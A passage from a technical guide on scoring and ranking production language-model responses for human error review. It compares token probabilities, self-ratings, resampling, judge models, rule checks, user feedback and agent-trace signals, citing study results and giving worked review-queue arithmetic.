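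Labelling mistakes distort the measured AUROC, and a larger sample does not correct this. Suppose reviewers misjudge 5 percent of the right responses and 5 percent of the wrong ones, whatever their trust scores. Of the roughly 95 responses in 1,000 that they label as wrong, half are actually right, and the score ranks those no lower than other right responses. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 will then appear to have one of about 0.70. Mittal and Mittal saw an extreme case in a second set of questions, which they labelled automatically by word overlap with reference answers. All four methods performed near chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, after reaching 0.69 to 0.89 on the trivia questions. They blamed the labels, which put the models' accuracy at around 60 percent, when published figures for models of that size are below 30 percent. Before a team rejects a score, it should have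 a second person reread the responses labelled as wrong, which takes about five hours for a sample of 1,000.

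## What does the answering model's own uncertainty reveal?

The model that wrote a response can also supply its trust score. The model computes probabilities as it writes, and a team can send it further requests to see whether it repeats the answer or marks the answer as correct. These scores are useful to the extent that the model's output is less certain when the answer is wrong. They usually do better than chance at ranking wrong responses below correct ones, but the advantage varies widely between models and tasks, and some popular benchmarks exaggerate it. They miss errors that the model repeats with high confidence.

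### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Let p_i be the probability of the i-th token in a response of N tokens, given the request and everything written before that token. The mean token log-probability is

(1/N) × Σ ln p_i.

The mean log-probability of a response's tokens is 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it falls as the tokens become less probable. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of minus this mean, which gives the same ranking with the scale reversed.

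Dividing the sum of the token log-probabilities by N keeps long responses from filling the queue, because the sum falls with every extra token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that dividing by length has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

The mean token log-probability can hide one improbable token among many probable ones. Suppose a reply about refunds has 20 tokens, and the token giving the number of days has a probability of 0.30 while the other 19 have 0.99 each. The mean is −0.070, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.93. If the reply had 200 tokens and the same improbable number, the mean would be −0.016, or 0.98 per token. The minimum token log-probability, the lowest ln p_i in the response, is ln 0.30 = −1.20 in both cases. But unusual phrasing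 also lowers the minimum, and a long response has more chances to contain some.

Both scores mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. If a reply could open equally well with "Refunds take" or "You will receive", the model splits its probability between the two, and the first token scores low even when both sentences would give the right number of days.

### Asking the model to check its answer

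A team can show the model its own answer and ask for a confidence rating, which takes one extra call. In *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude*, Goh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted the model to give a brief explanation and then a score from 1 to 5, which they used as the trust score. Scales of 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 performed worse in their tests.

Models tend to rate their own answers highly. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, found that ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 were nearly always above 90. They instead had the model assess its answer through two multiple-choice questions, the second asking whether it is really sure. The score is the average of the two replies, with "correct" counting as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Only five scores are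 possible, so many responses will be tied.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, obtained a finer score from a similar question. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probabilities of the two options instead of the option the model chose. Since a little probability may go to other tokens, a team can rescale the result:

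P(True) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. The model judged short answers considerably better when it first saw five of its own answers to the question, including the one being judged. This helped less for code and written-out maths solutions. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones, whichever model did the judging.

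### Asking the question again

If a wrong answer came from a near-random choice between alternatives, it will often change when the model answers the same request again. A team can send the request K more times, with some randomness in the sampling, and compare the new answers with the logged one. Agreement is

(resamples with the same meaning as the logged answer) / K.

Suppose a customer asked how long a refund takes and the system answered 14 days. Of eight resamples, six give 14 days, one gives 10 and one gives 30. Agreement is 6/8 = 0.75.

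Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues propose, also takes account of how the other answers are spread. It groups the resamples by meaning and computes

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the share of resamples in group c. For groups of 6, 1 and 1,

H = −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.125 ln 0.125 + 0.125 ln 0.125) = 0.74 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. With eight resamples, H runs from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 8 = 2.08, when all differ. Low entropy means high trust, so the team reads the responses with the highest entropy first. If the two stray answers had both been 30 days, agreement would still be 0.75, but the entropy would be 0.56.

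If the logged answer had been 30 days, agreement would drop to 0.125 but the entropy would stay at 0.74, because semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers to a request vary in meaning, regardless of which one the user received. This is a weakness for a review queue, but a team that has already generated the resamples can also compute agreement from them.

Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "14 days" and "two weeks" go together. They used GPT-3.5 for these checks and also tested a much smaller model trained to compare sentences. Their main version of the score weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, but counting answers, as above, worked about as well. The grouping can be too strict. When asked when a television service had launched, the model gave the full date in some resamples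 and only the year in others, so the method wrongly treated the answer as uncertain.

A handful of resamples is too few to distinguish a fairly stable answer from a completely stable one. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time, eight resamples will all repeat it with probability 0.9^8 = 0.43. More resamples help, but only slightly in Chen and Mueller's tests of a score based partly on agreement. Going from five resamples to ten raised the score's AUROC from 0.769 to 0.802 on commonsense questions, by 0.01 on two sets of maths problems, and not at all on trivia.

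Long responses need more work, because two 300-word replies rarely say exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to each question. A response with ten claims and two questions per claim would need 60 new answers, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

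### Questions with several right answers

Answers can also vary because a question has many correct ones. Kadavath and colleagues mention Owain Evans's suggestion of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked one of the 74 such numbers at random would always be right, but its eight resamples would usually be eight different numbers, with the maximum entropy of 2.08 nats. The token probabilities would be low too.

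Production logs contain many requests like this, such as drafting a reply or suggesting a subject line. If they make up a tenth of the traffic in the running example, there are 1,000 of them a day, four times the 250 places in the queue. A team can rank each kind of request separately, or check whether the resamples contradict the logged answer instead of whether they match it, since two good subject lines can differ without contradicting each other.

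### Composite scores

Chen and Mueller's method, BSDetector, combines resampling with self-rating. It first asks the model the question five more times, with an instruction to explain its reasoning step by step. For each new answer, a small language model estimates the probability that it contradicts the logged one. Let s_i be 1 minus that probability, and let r_i be 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The method then computes

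o_i = 0.8 s_i + 0.2 r_i

and averages the five values to get O. The two multiple-choice questions described earlier give the self-rating S, and the trust score is

C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S.

Suppose four of the five new answers match the logged one, with s = 0.98, and the fifth contradicts it, with s = 0.05. O is then 0.80. If the model answers "correct" to one follow-up question and "not sure" to the other, S is 0.75 and the trust score is 0.78. The score combines the two parts because a model may repeat a nonsensical answer every time and still mark it as incorrect when asked.

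On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, BSDetector reached an AUROC of 0.951 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.831 for self-rating alone and 0.660 for plain resampling. On trivia questions, the figures were 0.817, 0.655 and 0.689 respectively. Chen and Mueller also had people check GPT-4's verdicts on trivia answers. The corrected set was more reliable when the checkers started with the verdicts with the lowest BSDetector confidence scores than when they picked at random.

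Part of the gain on GSM8K came from the instruction to reason step by step. Without it, the AUROC fell to 0.837. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the original answers without that instruction and got only 47 percent right, so the resamples were probably more accurate than the originals. A system that already reasons before it answers would gain less. How the answers are compared also matters. On the commonsense questions, simple word overlap gave an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.769 for the full method.

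Cleanlab, the company where Mueller and Goh worked, sells a composite score called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes TLM as calling the underlying model several times to evaluate candidate answers, compute probabilities and check whether the candidates agree in meaning.

### What the scores cost and what the log must hold

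| Score | Extra model calls per response | Calls a day in the running example | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or minimum token log-probability | None | None | Token probabilities, stored when the model answered |
| Self-rating | 1 | 10,000 | Request, response and any documents the model saw |
| P(True) | 1 | 10,000 | The same, and an interface that returns token probabilities for the new call |
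| P(True) with four new answers shown beside the logged one | 5 | 50,000 | The same, and everything needed to repeat the request |
| Agreement among 8 resamples | 8, plus comparisons | 80,000 | Everything needed to repeat the request |
| Semantic entropy from 8 resamples | 8, plus 14 to 56 comparisons | 80,000 | Everything needed to repeat the request |
| BSDetector | 7, plus 10 comparisons by a small model | 70,000 | Everything needed to repeat the request |

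To repeat a request, the team needs the system's instructions, the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents, the model version and the sampling settings. If the team searches for the documents again and the refund policy has changed, the new answers will differ from the logged one because of the new policy rather than the model's uncertainty. When the system calls other software, the team should give the model the stored results of those calls, because running them again could issue the same refund with every repeat.

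Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but not every provider returns them. OpenAI did not return them for GPT-3.5 Turbo when Chen and Mueller tested it in 2023, but it had added them for GPT-4 by June 2024, when Farquhar and colleagues published. In September 2024, Goh and colleagues reported that Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not offer them. This can change, so a team should check the current documentation for its exact model before planning to use this score. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can recompute the probabilities later by passing the stored prompt and response through the same model.

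A team can use a score that takes little compute, such as token probability, to choose which responses to resample. Resampling only the 1,000 responses with the lowest token probability would take 8,000 calls instead of 80,000. If token probability has an AUROC of 0.80, those 1,000 responses would contain about 211 of the 500 errors, under the normal model used earlier to convert AUROC into errors found. With a perfect second score, people would then find at most 211 errors in the 250 responses they read, compared with 88 using token probability alone.

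### Cleanlab's benchmark

In September 2024, Goh and colleagues compared TLM, their company's own product, with two simple alternatives, mean token log-probability and self-rating, on five sets of questions. The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-4o, which much newer models have since overtaken.

| Questions | Token probability | Self-rating | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science, multiple choice) | 0.815 | 0.686 | 0.850 |
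| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.817 |
| SVAMP (elementary maths) | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.788 |
| Diagnosis (medical conditions from symptoms) | 0.730 | 0.596 | 0.722 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.659 |

TLM did best on four of the five sets and was slightly behind token probability on the fifth. If each score had the same AUROC in the running example as on ARC, the normal model predicts that reading 250 responses would find about 116 errors with TLM, 96 with token probability and 45 with self-rating. With the GSM8K AUROCs, TLM would find about 38 errors. Token probability would find about 7, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from random reading, because its AUROC on GSM8K was below 0.5, which means that wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones.

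The same score can perform very differently with another model. In April 2024, Athalye and colleagues published a similar test with GPT-4, in which token probability reached 0.883 on GSM8K, self-rating 0.868 and TLM 0.994. But the self-ratings that Goh and colleagues collected from Claude 3 Haiku were close to useless on all five sets, with AUROCs between 0.479 and 0.551. A team that changes its model therefore has to retest its trust score, even if the requests stay the same.

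Every question in Cleanlab's benchmark had a single correct answer. This made grading reliable, but it also meant that the benchmark didn't test TLM on requests with many good answers, which are hard to score with any method that relies on resampling.

### How researchers build the benchmarks

Farquhar and colleagues tested their own method, semantic entropy, on six open models and five sets of questions. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for P(True) with labelled examples in the prompt. They withheld the source passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. A production system that is right 95 percent of the time may well have such passages. Its remaining errors may then come from misreading a document more often than from lacking the knowledge, and these results do not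 show how well semantic entropy detects misreadings.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported output) comes from how researchers built the benchmarks. In four of the six datasets they examined, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A probe of the model's activations scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

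The other two datasets contain freely written answers. RAGTruth is the more like a production log of the two, because a system wrote its responses from retrieved documents and human experts labelled them. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.52 for mean token log-probability, 0.55 for P(True), and 0.54 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares a response with ten resamples. Under the normal model, a reviewer using a signal with an AUROC of 0.55 would find about 18 errors in 250 responses, hardly more than by reading at random.

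These results need some caution because the paper's text and results table disagree. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table includes one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The labelled responses also appear to come from models other than those under test. If so, the token probabilities measure how likely Llama would have been to write another model's text, not how uncertain the answering model was. A team that has stored probabilities from its own system may see better results, but it has reason to test those probabilities before relying on them.

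Results for different units of text are not comparable either. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that scores with similar names can measure quite different abilities depending on whether the benchmark labels whole responses, passages or single claims. If each response makes ten independent claims and 5 percent of responses contain a false one, only about 0.5 percent of the claims are false. A method that identifies false claims well may still rank whole responses badly, depending on how it combines the scores of each response's ten claims.

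### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested SelfCheckGPT on two of them, versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 70 billion parameters. On HaluBench, the second dataset of freely written answers, the AUROCs were 0.524 and 0.635, within the range of 0.46 to 0.68 for the ten other models. On questions about common misconceptions, they were 0.495 and 0.533. So resampling was about as weak for these two as for the rest, though two models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general. Athalye and colleagues report that TLM cut the wrong answers of OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 20 percent, but it did so by choosing among candidate answers, and the figure doesn't measure how well TLM would order a review queue.

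Token probability may be a poor guide to errors when a model writes out its working before answering. The final answer mostly copies the number reached in the working, so its tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if the working contains a mistake. The probabilities within the working may be more informative, but a team can use them only if the provider returns them. Resampling also takes more compute, because the model has to generate the working again for each new answer.

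### How researchers grade the answers

A benchmark also needs a way to label thousands of answers as right or wrong. Many papers use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether each answer was correct. People who checked 200 of the answers, including many on which the two methods differed, agreed with GPT-4o mini far more often than with ROUGE-L.

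The perplexity of Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's labels. That is a drop of 31 percent, though Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9 percent because they divide the difference by the lower figure. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC across three sets of questions hardly changed for either score.

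Resampling was not clearly worth the extra computation. When the prompt included five example answers, semantic entropy, which used ten resamples per question, averaged 0.773 with Llama, slightly below perplexity at 0.784. Resampling did help with Mistral, where semantic entropy averaged 0.732 and perplexity 0.645.

Much of the inflation came from answer length. ROUGE-L penalises extra words, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold for being marked correct, even when they were right, so any score that ranks long answers low will seem to detect errors. When Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, without changing any facts, the measured AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

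Length was also informative when GPT-4o mini did the grading, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The number of tokens alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 with Mistral, better than perplexity, and 0.671 with Llama. The relation may be weaker or reversed in a log where the careful answers are the long ones. But every log contains the length of each response, so it is worth including when a team compares scores on its labelled sample. If making 80,000 extra calls a day finds no more errors than sorting by length within each kind of request, the team doesn't need to pay for them.

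## What do judge models, rule checks and user behaviour add?

The answering model's uncertainty is little help in finding wrong responses that the model gave with high confidence. Signals from outside the model help most when they add information it lacked or didn't use, such as a policy document or a customer's order record.

### How a judge model assesses a response

A judge model is a language model that a team uses to assess a response. A production log contains no reference answers, so the team gives the judge the user's request, the response, any documents the system retrieved, and a description of what counts as an error. The judge usually writes its reasoning and then gives a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect".

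Judge models that lack a reference answer tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge their own and one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems, the judges' own solutions were wrong more often, and the judges rejected more right answers. In the hard group, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1 percent of the wrongful rejections.

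Retrieved documents give the judge a better reference for checking a response. The team can split the response into claims and have the judge decide whether the documents support, contradict or don't mention each one. If a reply promises a refund in 14 days and free return postage, but the policy gives only a refund time of 10 days, the policy contradicts the 14-day claim and doesn't mention the postage. One false claim makes the response wrong, so the response should get the score of its least supported claim.

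This check compares the response with documents that may be outdated or concern the wrong product. It also passes a response that leaves out an important condition, because every claim in the response still has support. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models detect omissions, contradictions and hallucinations in chains of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest to detect for every model and for people. A team can look for omissions by reversing the check, so that the judge lists the policy conditions that apply to the request and then looks for each one in the response.

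### Why a yes-or-no verdict makes a poor queue

Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of wrong responses and wrongly flags 10 percent of right ones. In the running example, it flags 400 of the 500 wrong responses and 950 of the 9,500 right ones, 1,350 in all. The team can read only 250 of these and has no reason to prefer one flag to another. If it picks at random, it finds about 250 × 400/1,350 = 74 errors. That is about six times as many as it would find without a judge, but it could find many more if the same judge ranked the responses.

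The number of flags also doesn't depend on how many responses a team can review. In Label Studio's *LLM Evaluation*, a tutorial that used an older model, three automatic methods for finding mistakes flagged 157, 211 and 1,556 of the same 10,000 labels on app reviews. A team that can review 250 would run out of flags with the first two methods and have about six times as many as it could review with the third.

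The judge computes a probability for each possible verdict before it writes one, and these probabilities can be used to rank responses that receive the same verdict. Gulati and Wunder ask the judge whether the response is correct and use p(yes), the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This is the same calculation as P(True), but a team can apply it to any judge that returns token probabilities. Two responses with the verdict "no" might have p(yes) of 0.45 and 0.02, and reviewers would read the one with 0.02 first.

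Under the normal model used earlier, a score with the 80 and 10 percent rates above at one cutoff has an AUROC of about 0.93. A reviewer who read the 250 lowest-scoring responses would then find about 184 errors instead of 74.

Real judges may do much worse than this. Gulati and Wunder had three models judge their own answers to two sets of maths problems. In the case most like the running example, where 6.1 percent of the answers were wrong, a 5 percent review budget gave a queue precision of about 32 percent. Error recall ranged from 8 to 31 percent across the six combinations of model and problem set. In the combination with the lowest recall, almost half of the answers were wrong, so no ranking could have caught more than about 10 percent of the errors within that budget.

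If the judge reasons before it gives a verdict, the verdict's probability will often be close to 0 or 1, as with the final answers of reasoning models. The team can instead run the judge several times and use the share of runs that end in "correct" as the score, though many responses will then have the same score.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge cannot flag an error that it would make itself, unless something in the prompt corrects the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random choice would give 33 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed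 more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, grading the other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. In a review queue, these shared errors would get high trust scores and nobody would read them.

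Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The main group of judges consisted of five small open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

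In the running example, a second judge helps much less if its mistakes are correlated with the first judge's. Suppose each judge catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of right responses, and the team reads only responses that both flag. If their mistakes are independent, both judges flag the same 320 wrong responses and 95 right ones, and reading 250 of these finds about 193 errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56 among right and wrong responses alike, both flag the same 365 wrong responses and 574 right ones, and reading 250 finds about 97 errors, compared with 74 using one judge.

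Judges of different ability shared fewer errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent, so adding a different judge helps only if it is also accurate enough.

A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they used more computation. The paper suggests several possible causes, including shared training, over-literal reading and unwritten grading conventions. A team can fix the last of these, so when every judge disagrees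 with the reviewers, it should check its instructions before trying another judge.

### Errors that are harder to recognise

Judges also miss a larger share of errors when a stronger model makes them. When Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B judge wrong maths solutions, it rejected 68 percent of those by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3 32B. At those rates, the judge would flag 340 of the 500 errors in the running example if the weaker model had made them, and 85 if the stronger one had. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the difference did not arise simply because the stronger models' errors were on harder problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

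The weaker models' solutions more often contained visible faults, such as contradictions. The stronger models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the judge had no obvious error to catch. A better judge did not always help. On answers from strong models, filtering with GPT-4o improved accuracy little more than filtering with a 7-billion-parameter model.

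*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models on five benchmarks. It measured how well other language models could distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones based on its justifications. The most accurate models' answers tended to be among the hardest to classify, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise.

Both studies used questions with known answers, and the effect may be weaker for customer requests that a judge can check against a document. Even so, if the judge flags fewer responses after a team upgrades the answering model, the system may be making fewer errors, or the judge may have stopped detecting them.

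### What helps a judge

Judge models can do about as well as people when they have a narrow question and all the evidence they need. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 2,458 pairs, each with an output and one criterion, and asked whether the output met the criterion. One criterion was that the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. People labelled every pair, and the researchers had removed criteria that were subjective or needed missing information.

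The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on outputs that met the criterion and its accuracy on outputs that did not. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7 percent and the human reference scored 94.5 percent. On the traces of coding agents, the best judge scored 89.4 percent and the human reference scored 90.5 percent.

Even a judge this accurate would flag more right responses than wrong ones in the running example, so its flags still need to be ranked. If it judged 94.7 percent of both right and wrong responses correctly, it would flag about 474 errors and 504 right responses. At 89.4 percent, it would flag about 447 errors and 1,007 right responses.

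Asking about one criterion at a time also prevents the judge from weighing criteria in ways the team did not choose. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gave six models the scores of two responses on five criteria and told them to declare no winner if each response was better on at least one. With reasoning switched off or absent, they picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 such cases. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but a model cannot work out the team's preferred trade-off by reasoning if the instructions leave it out. Separate questions take more calls. Checking 10,000 responses a day on five criteria takes 50,000 calls. Peng and colleagues found that putting several criteria in one call saved effort but reduced accuracy.

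Another way to use more computation is to repeat each judgment and take the majority vote. In the same study, this made judges more reliable, with diminishing returns. It corrects occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Tools address that weakness more directly. A judge that can run the code, look up the customer's order or search the current policy doesn't have to rely on its own answer, which was the source of the shared mistakes and many of the wrongful rejections. How much a tool helps depends on whether it provides the fact the judge is missing. A team can measure the benefit by running the judge with and without the tool on the same labelled responses.

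### Rule checks

Ordinary software can find some errors without a judge model. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which describes a database for agent traces, mentions checks on which actions an agent may take, the arguments it passes to tools and unusual sequences of calls. Similar rules work for replies to users.

| Check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The reply has every required field and stays within the length limit | Wrong content in the right format |
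| Arithmetic | The total equals the sum of the items | A correct sum of the wrong items |
| Citations | The cited document exists and contains the quoted words | A genuine quotation that does not support the claim |
| Tool arguments | The order belongs to this customer and the refund does not exceed the price | A permitted action that the customer did not ask for |

Rules take very little compute to run on all 10,000 responses, give the same result every time and can catch errors that the answering model would miss. But they find only errors that someone has thought of and can define exactly. A system that is right 95 percent of the time may already apply the obvious rules before it replies.

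When a broken rule proves that a response is wrong, reviewers do not need to confirm it, and the software can report the failure directly to the engineers. Rules that sometimes raise false alarms, such as an arithmetic check that does not account for discounts, are better used as one signal among several.

### What users do next

Users may have information that neither model has, such as whether the suggested fix worked. The most direct signal is a negative rating, but most users never rate anything. Suppose 4 percent of users who get a wrong answer click thumbs-down, and so do 0.5 percent of those who get a right one. The team then receives about 20 negative ratings for wrong answers and about 48 for right ones. A queue of all these responses has a precision of 30 percent, as good as the yes-or-no judge, but it misses the other 480 wrong answers.

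The user's later messages provide more evidence. *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps* (Annabell, 2026), published by the monitoring company Langfuse, recommends having a judge answer narrow questions about the user's last message, such as whether the user swore or showed intense frustration, disagreed with the answer, or asked for more detail. Swearing or intense frustration is a strong sign of trouble, but checking for it has low recall because most frustrated users do not swear. A user who repeats or rephrases the question may also have received a poor answer, though some people rephrase to add a condition.

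Requests for a human are ambiguous too. Under Annabell's instructions, such a request counts as disagreement only if the user also objects to the answer, since some people prefer to talk to a person. A thumbs-down can also be a reaction to the policy, for example when a customer is correctly told that a refund is not possible.

More importantly, users report only the errors they notice. A customer who reads that a refund takes 14 days when it takes 10 has no reason to complain. User signals also arrive after the response, so they cannot help a team hold back wrong answers.

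### Trace data

Each trace in the log already records how long the system took, how many tools it called and how often it retried, and failures sometimes affect these numbers. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which longer and more variable traces of coding agents were often associated with failure. But a system can also produce a long trace while answering a difficult request correctly, and it can quickly give a wrong answer if it misreads a policy on its first attempt.

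Surface features of the text can also help. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven of them, including the numbers of words, lines and digits in a maths solution. Its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.80 even when they trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other.

Husain and Shankar's guide *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025, revised September 2026) compares five ways to choose traces, ordered from the most exploratory to the most targeted.

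| Method | What reviewers read | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Traces drawn with equal probability | A small batch can miss rare cases |
| Clustering | Examples from each group of similar traces | The groups depend on the chosen features and settings |
| Data analysis | Traces with extreme values, such as high latency or many tool calls | The extreme value may be unrelated to quality |
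| Classification | Traces that a judge or another model flags | It favours problems that the model can already detect |
| Feedback | Traces with negative user feedback | Users do not report every problem |

They advise teams to start with the exploratory methods and rely more on specific signals as they learn how their system fails. A trust score built from judges, feedback and trace data belongs at the targeted end of this list. Their companion guide, *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (2025), adds that a generic metric can point to traces worth reading even if it does not measure quality.

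### Scoring long agent traces

An agent that works through dozens of steps can be scored by its final outcome, by each step or by its worst step. The final outcome is the simplest to check, for example by whether the code passes its tests or the booking appears in the database. But an agent can reach a good outcome through careless work. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that Sahoo and colleagues found faults such as blind retries or missing verification in 10.7 percent of the passing coding traces they examined. Their system, *AgentLens* (2026), compares each trace with a reference model of the task and gives it a score from 0 to 100 based on which stages the agent went through and in what order.

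Scoring each step shows a reviewer where to look, but the judge has to process a lot of text. The coding traces Peng and colleagues used averaged about 49,000 tokens. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that runs hundreds of traces a day, each with several dozen steps, through small open models within its normal budget. The company has no labels for individual steps, so its report that small models were sufficient is better evidence about cost and speed than about accuracy.

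A team that scores each step of a trace must combine those scores into one. Averaging them can hide a single serious mistake. Suppose a trace has 40 steps, one with a risk of 0.90 and the others with 0.02 each. Its average risk is 0.042, which is lower than the average for a trace whose steps all have a harmless risk of 0.05. Ranking by the highest-risk step instead places the first trace well above the second.

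Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, use a compromise. For each step they compute several warning signs, including improbable wording, repetition of earlier messages, and a mismatch between the agent's action and the tool's output or between its message and the user's reply. The risk of the step is the largest of these after weighting. The risk of the whole trace is

(1 − w) × (average of the riskiest steps) + w × (risk of the worst step),

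where w is between 0 and 1. If the average covers the riskiest tenth of the 40 steps in the example, it is (0.90 + 3 × 0.02)/4 = 0.24, and with w = 0.5 the trace scores 0.57.

In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with three models in each, TRACER predicted failed tasks with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81, better than all four alternatives in every case. Under the normal model, that would mean about 42 to 93 errors in 250 reads. Taking the largest warning sign in each step also worked better than adding the signs up in all nine cases, though usually by less than 0.03 on sets of 50 to 115 tasks. Because that comparison is about combining signs within a step, it does not show that the worst step is a better guide than the average over all steps.

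Worst-step scores also rise with length. If each sound step has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a sound trace has a 5 percent chance of at least one false alarm if it has 5 steps and a 33 percent chance if it has 40. The team can correct for this by ranking each trace against others of similar length.

Signals visible in the trace may be as good as those from inside the model. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) tested five models on two sets of web tasks. Features of how the agent interacted with websites were competitive with internal signals overall, though not in every case. Resampling the agent's decisions ten times added information on only one of the two sets.

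### One score from several signals

Combining signals helps most when they fail for different reasons. In the running example, the odds that a response is wrong are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag from the judge multiplies these odds by 0.80/0.10 = 8, raising the chance of an error to 30 percent. At the rates assumed earlier, a thumbs-down also multiplies them by 0.04/0.005 = 8. If the two signals are independent among right responses and among wrong ones, a response with both has odds of 64 to 19, or a 77 percent chance of being wrong. Two judges that make the same mistakes do not provide this gain.

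Logistic regression estimates suitable weights from labelled responses. It models the chance P that a response is wrong as

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ,

where each x is a signal, such as the judge's p(yes), the token log-probability or a 1 for a broken rule, and each β is its weight. Because the model estimates all the weights together, a second judge that mostly repeats the first gets little extra weight. The trust score is 1 − P. Most responses have no user rating, so "no rating" should be a value of its own rather than count as approval.

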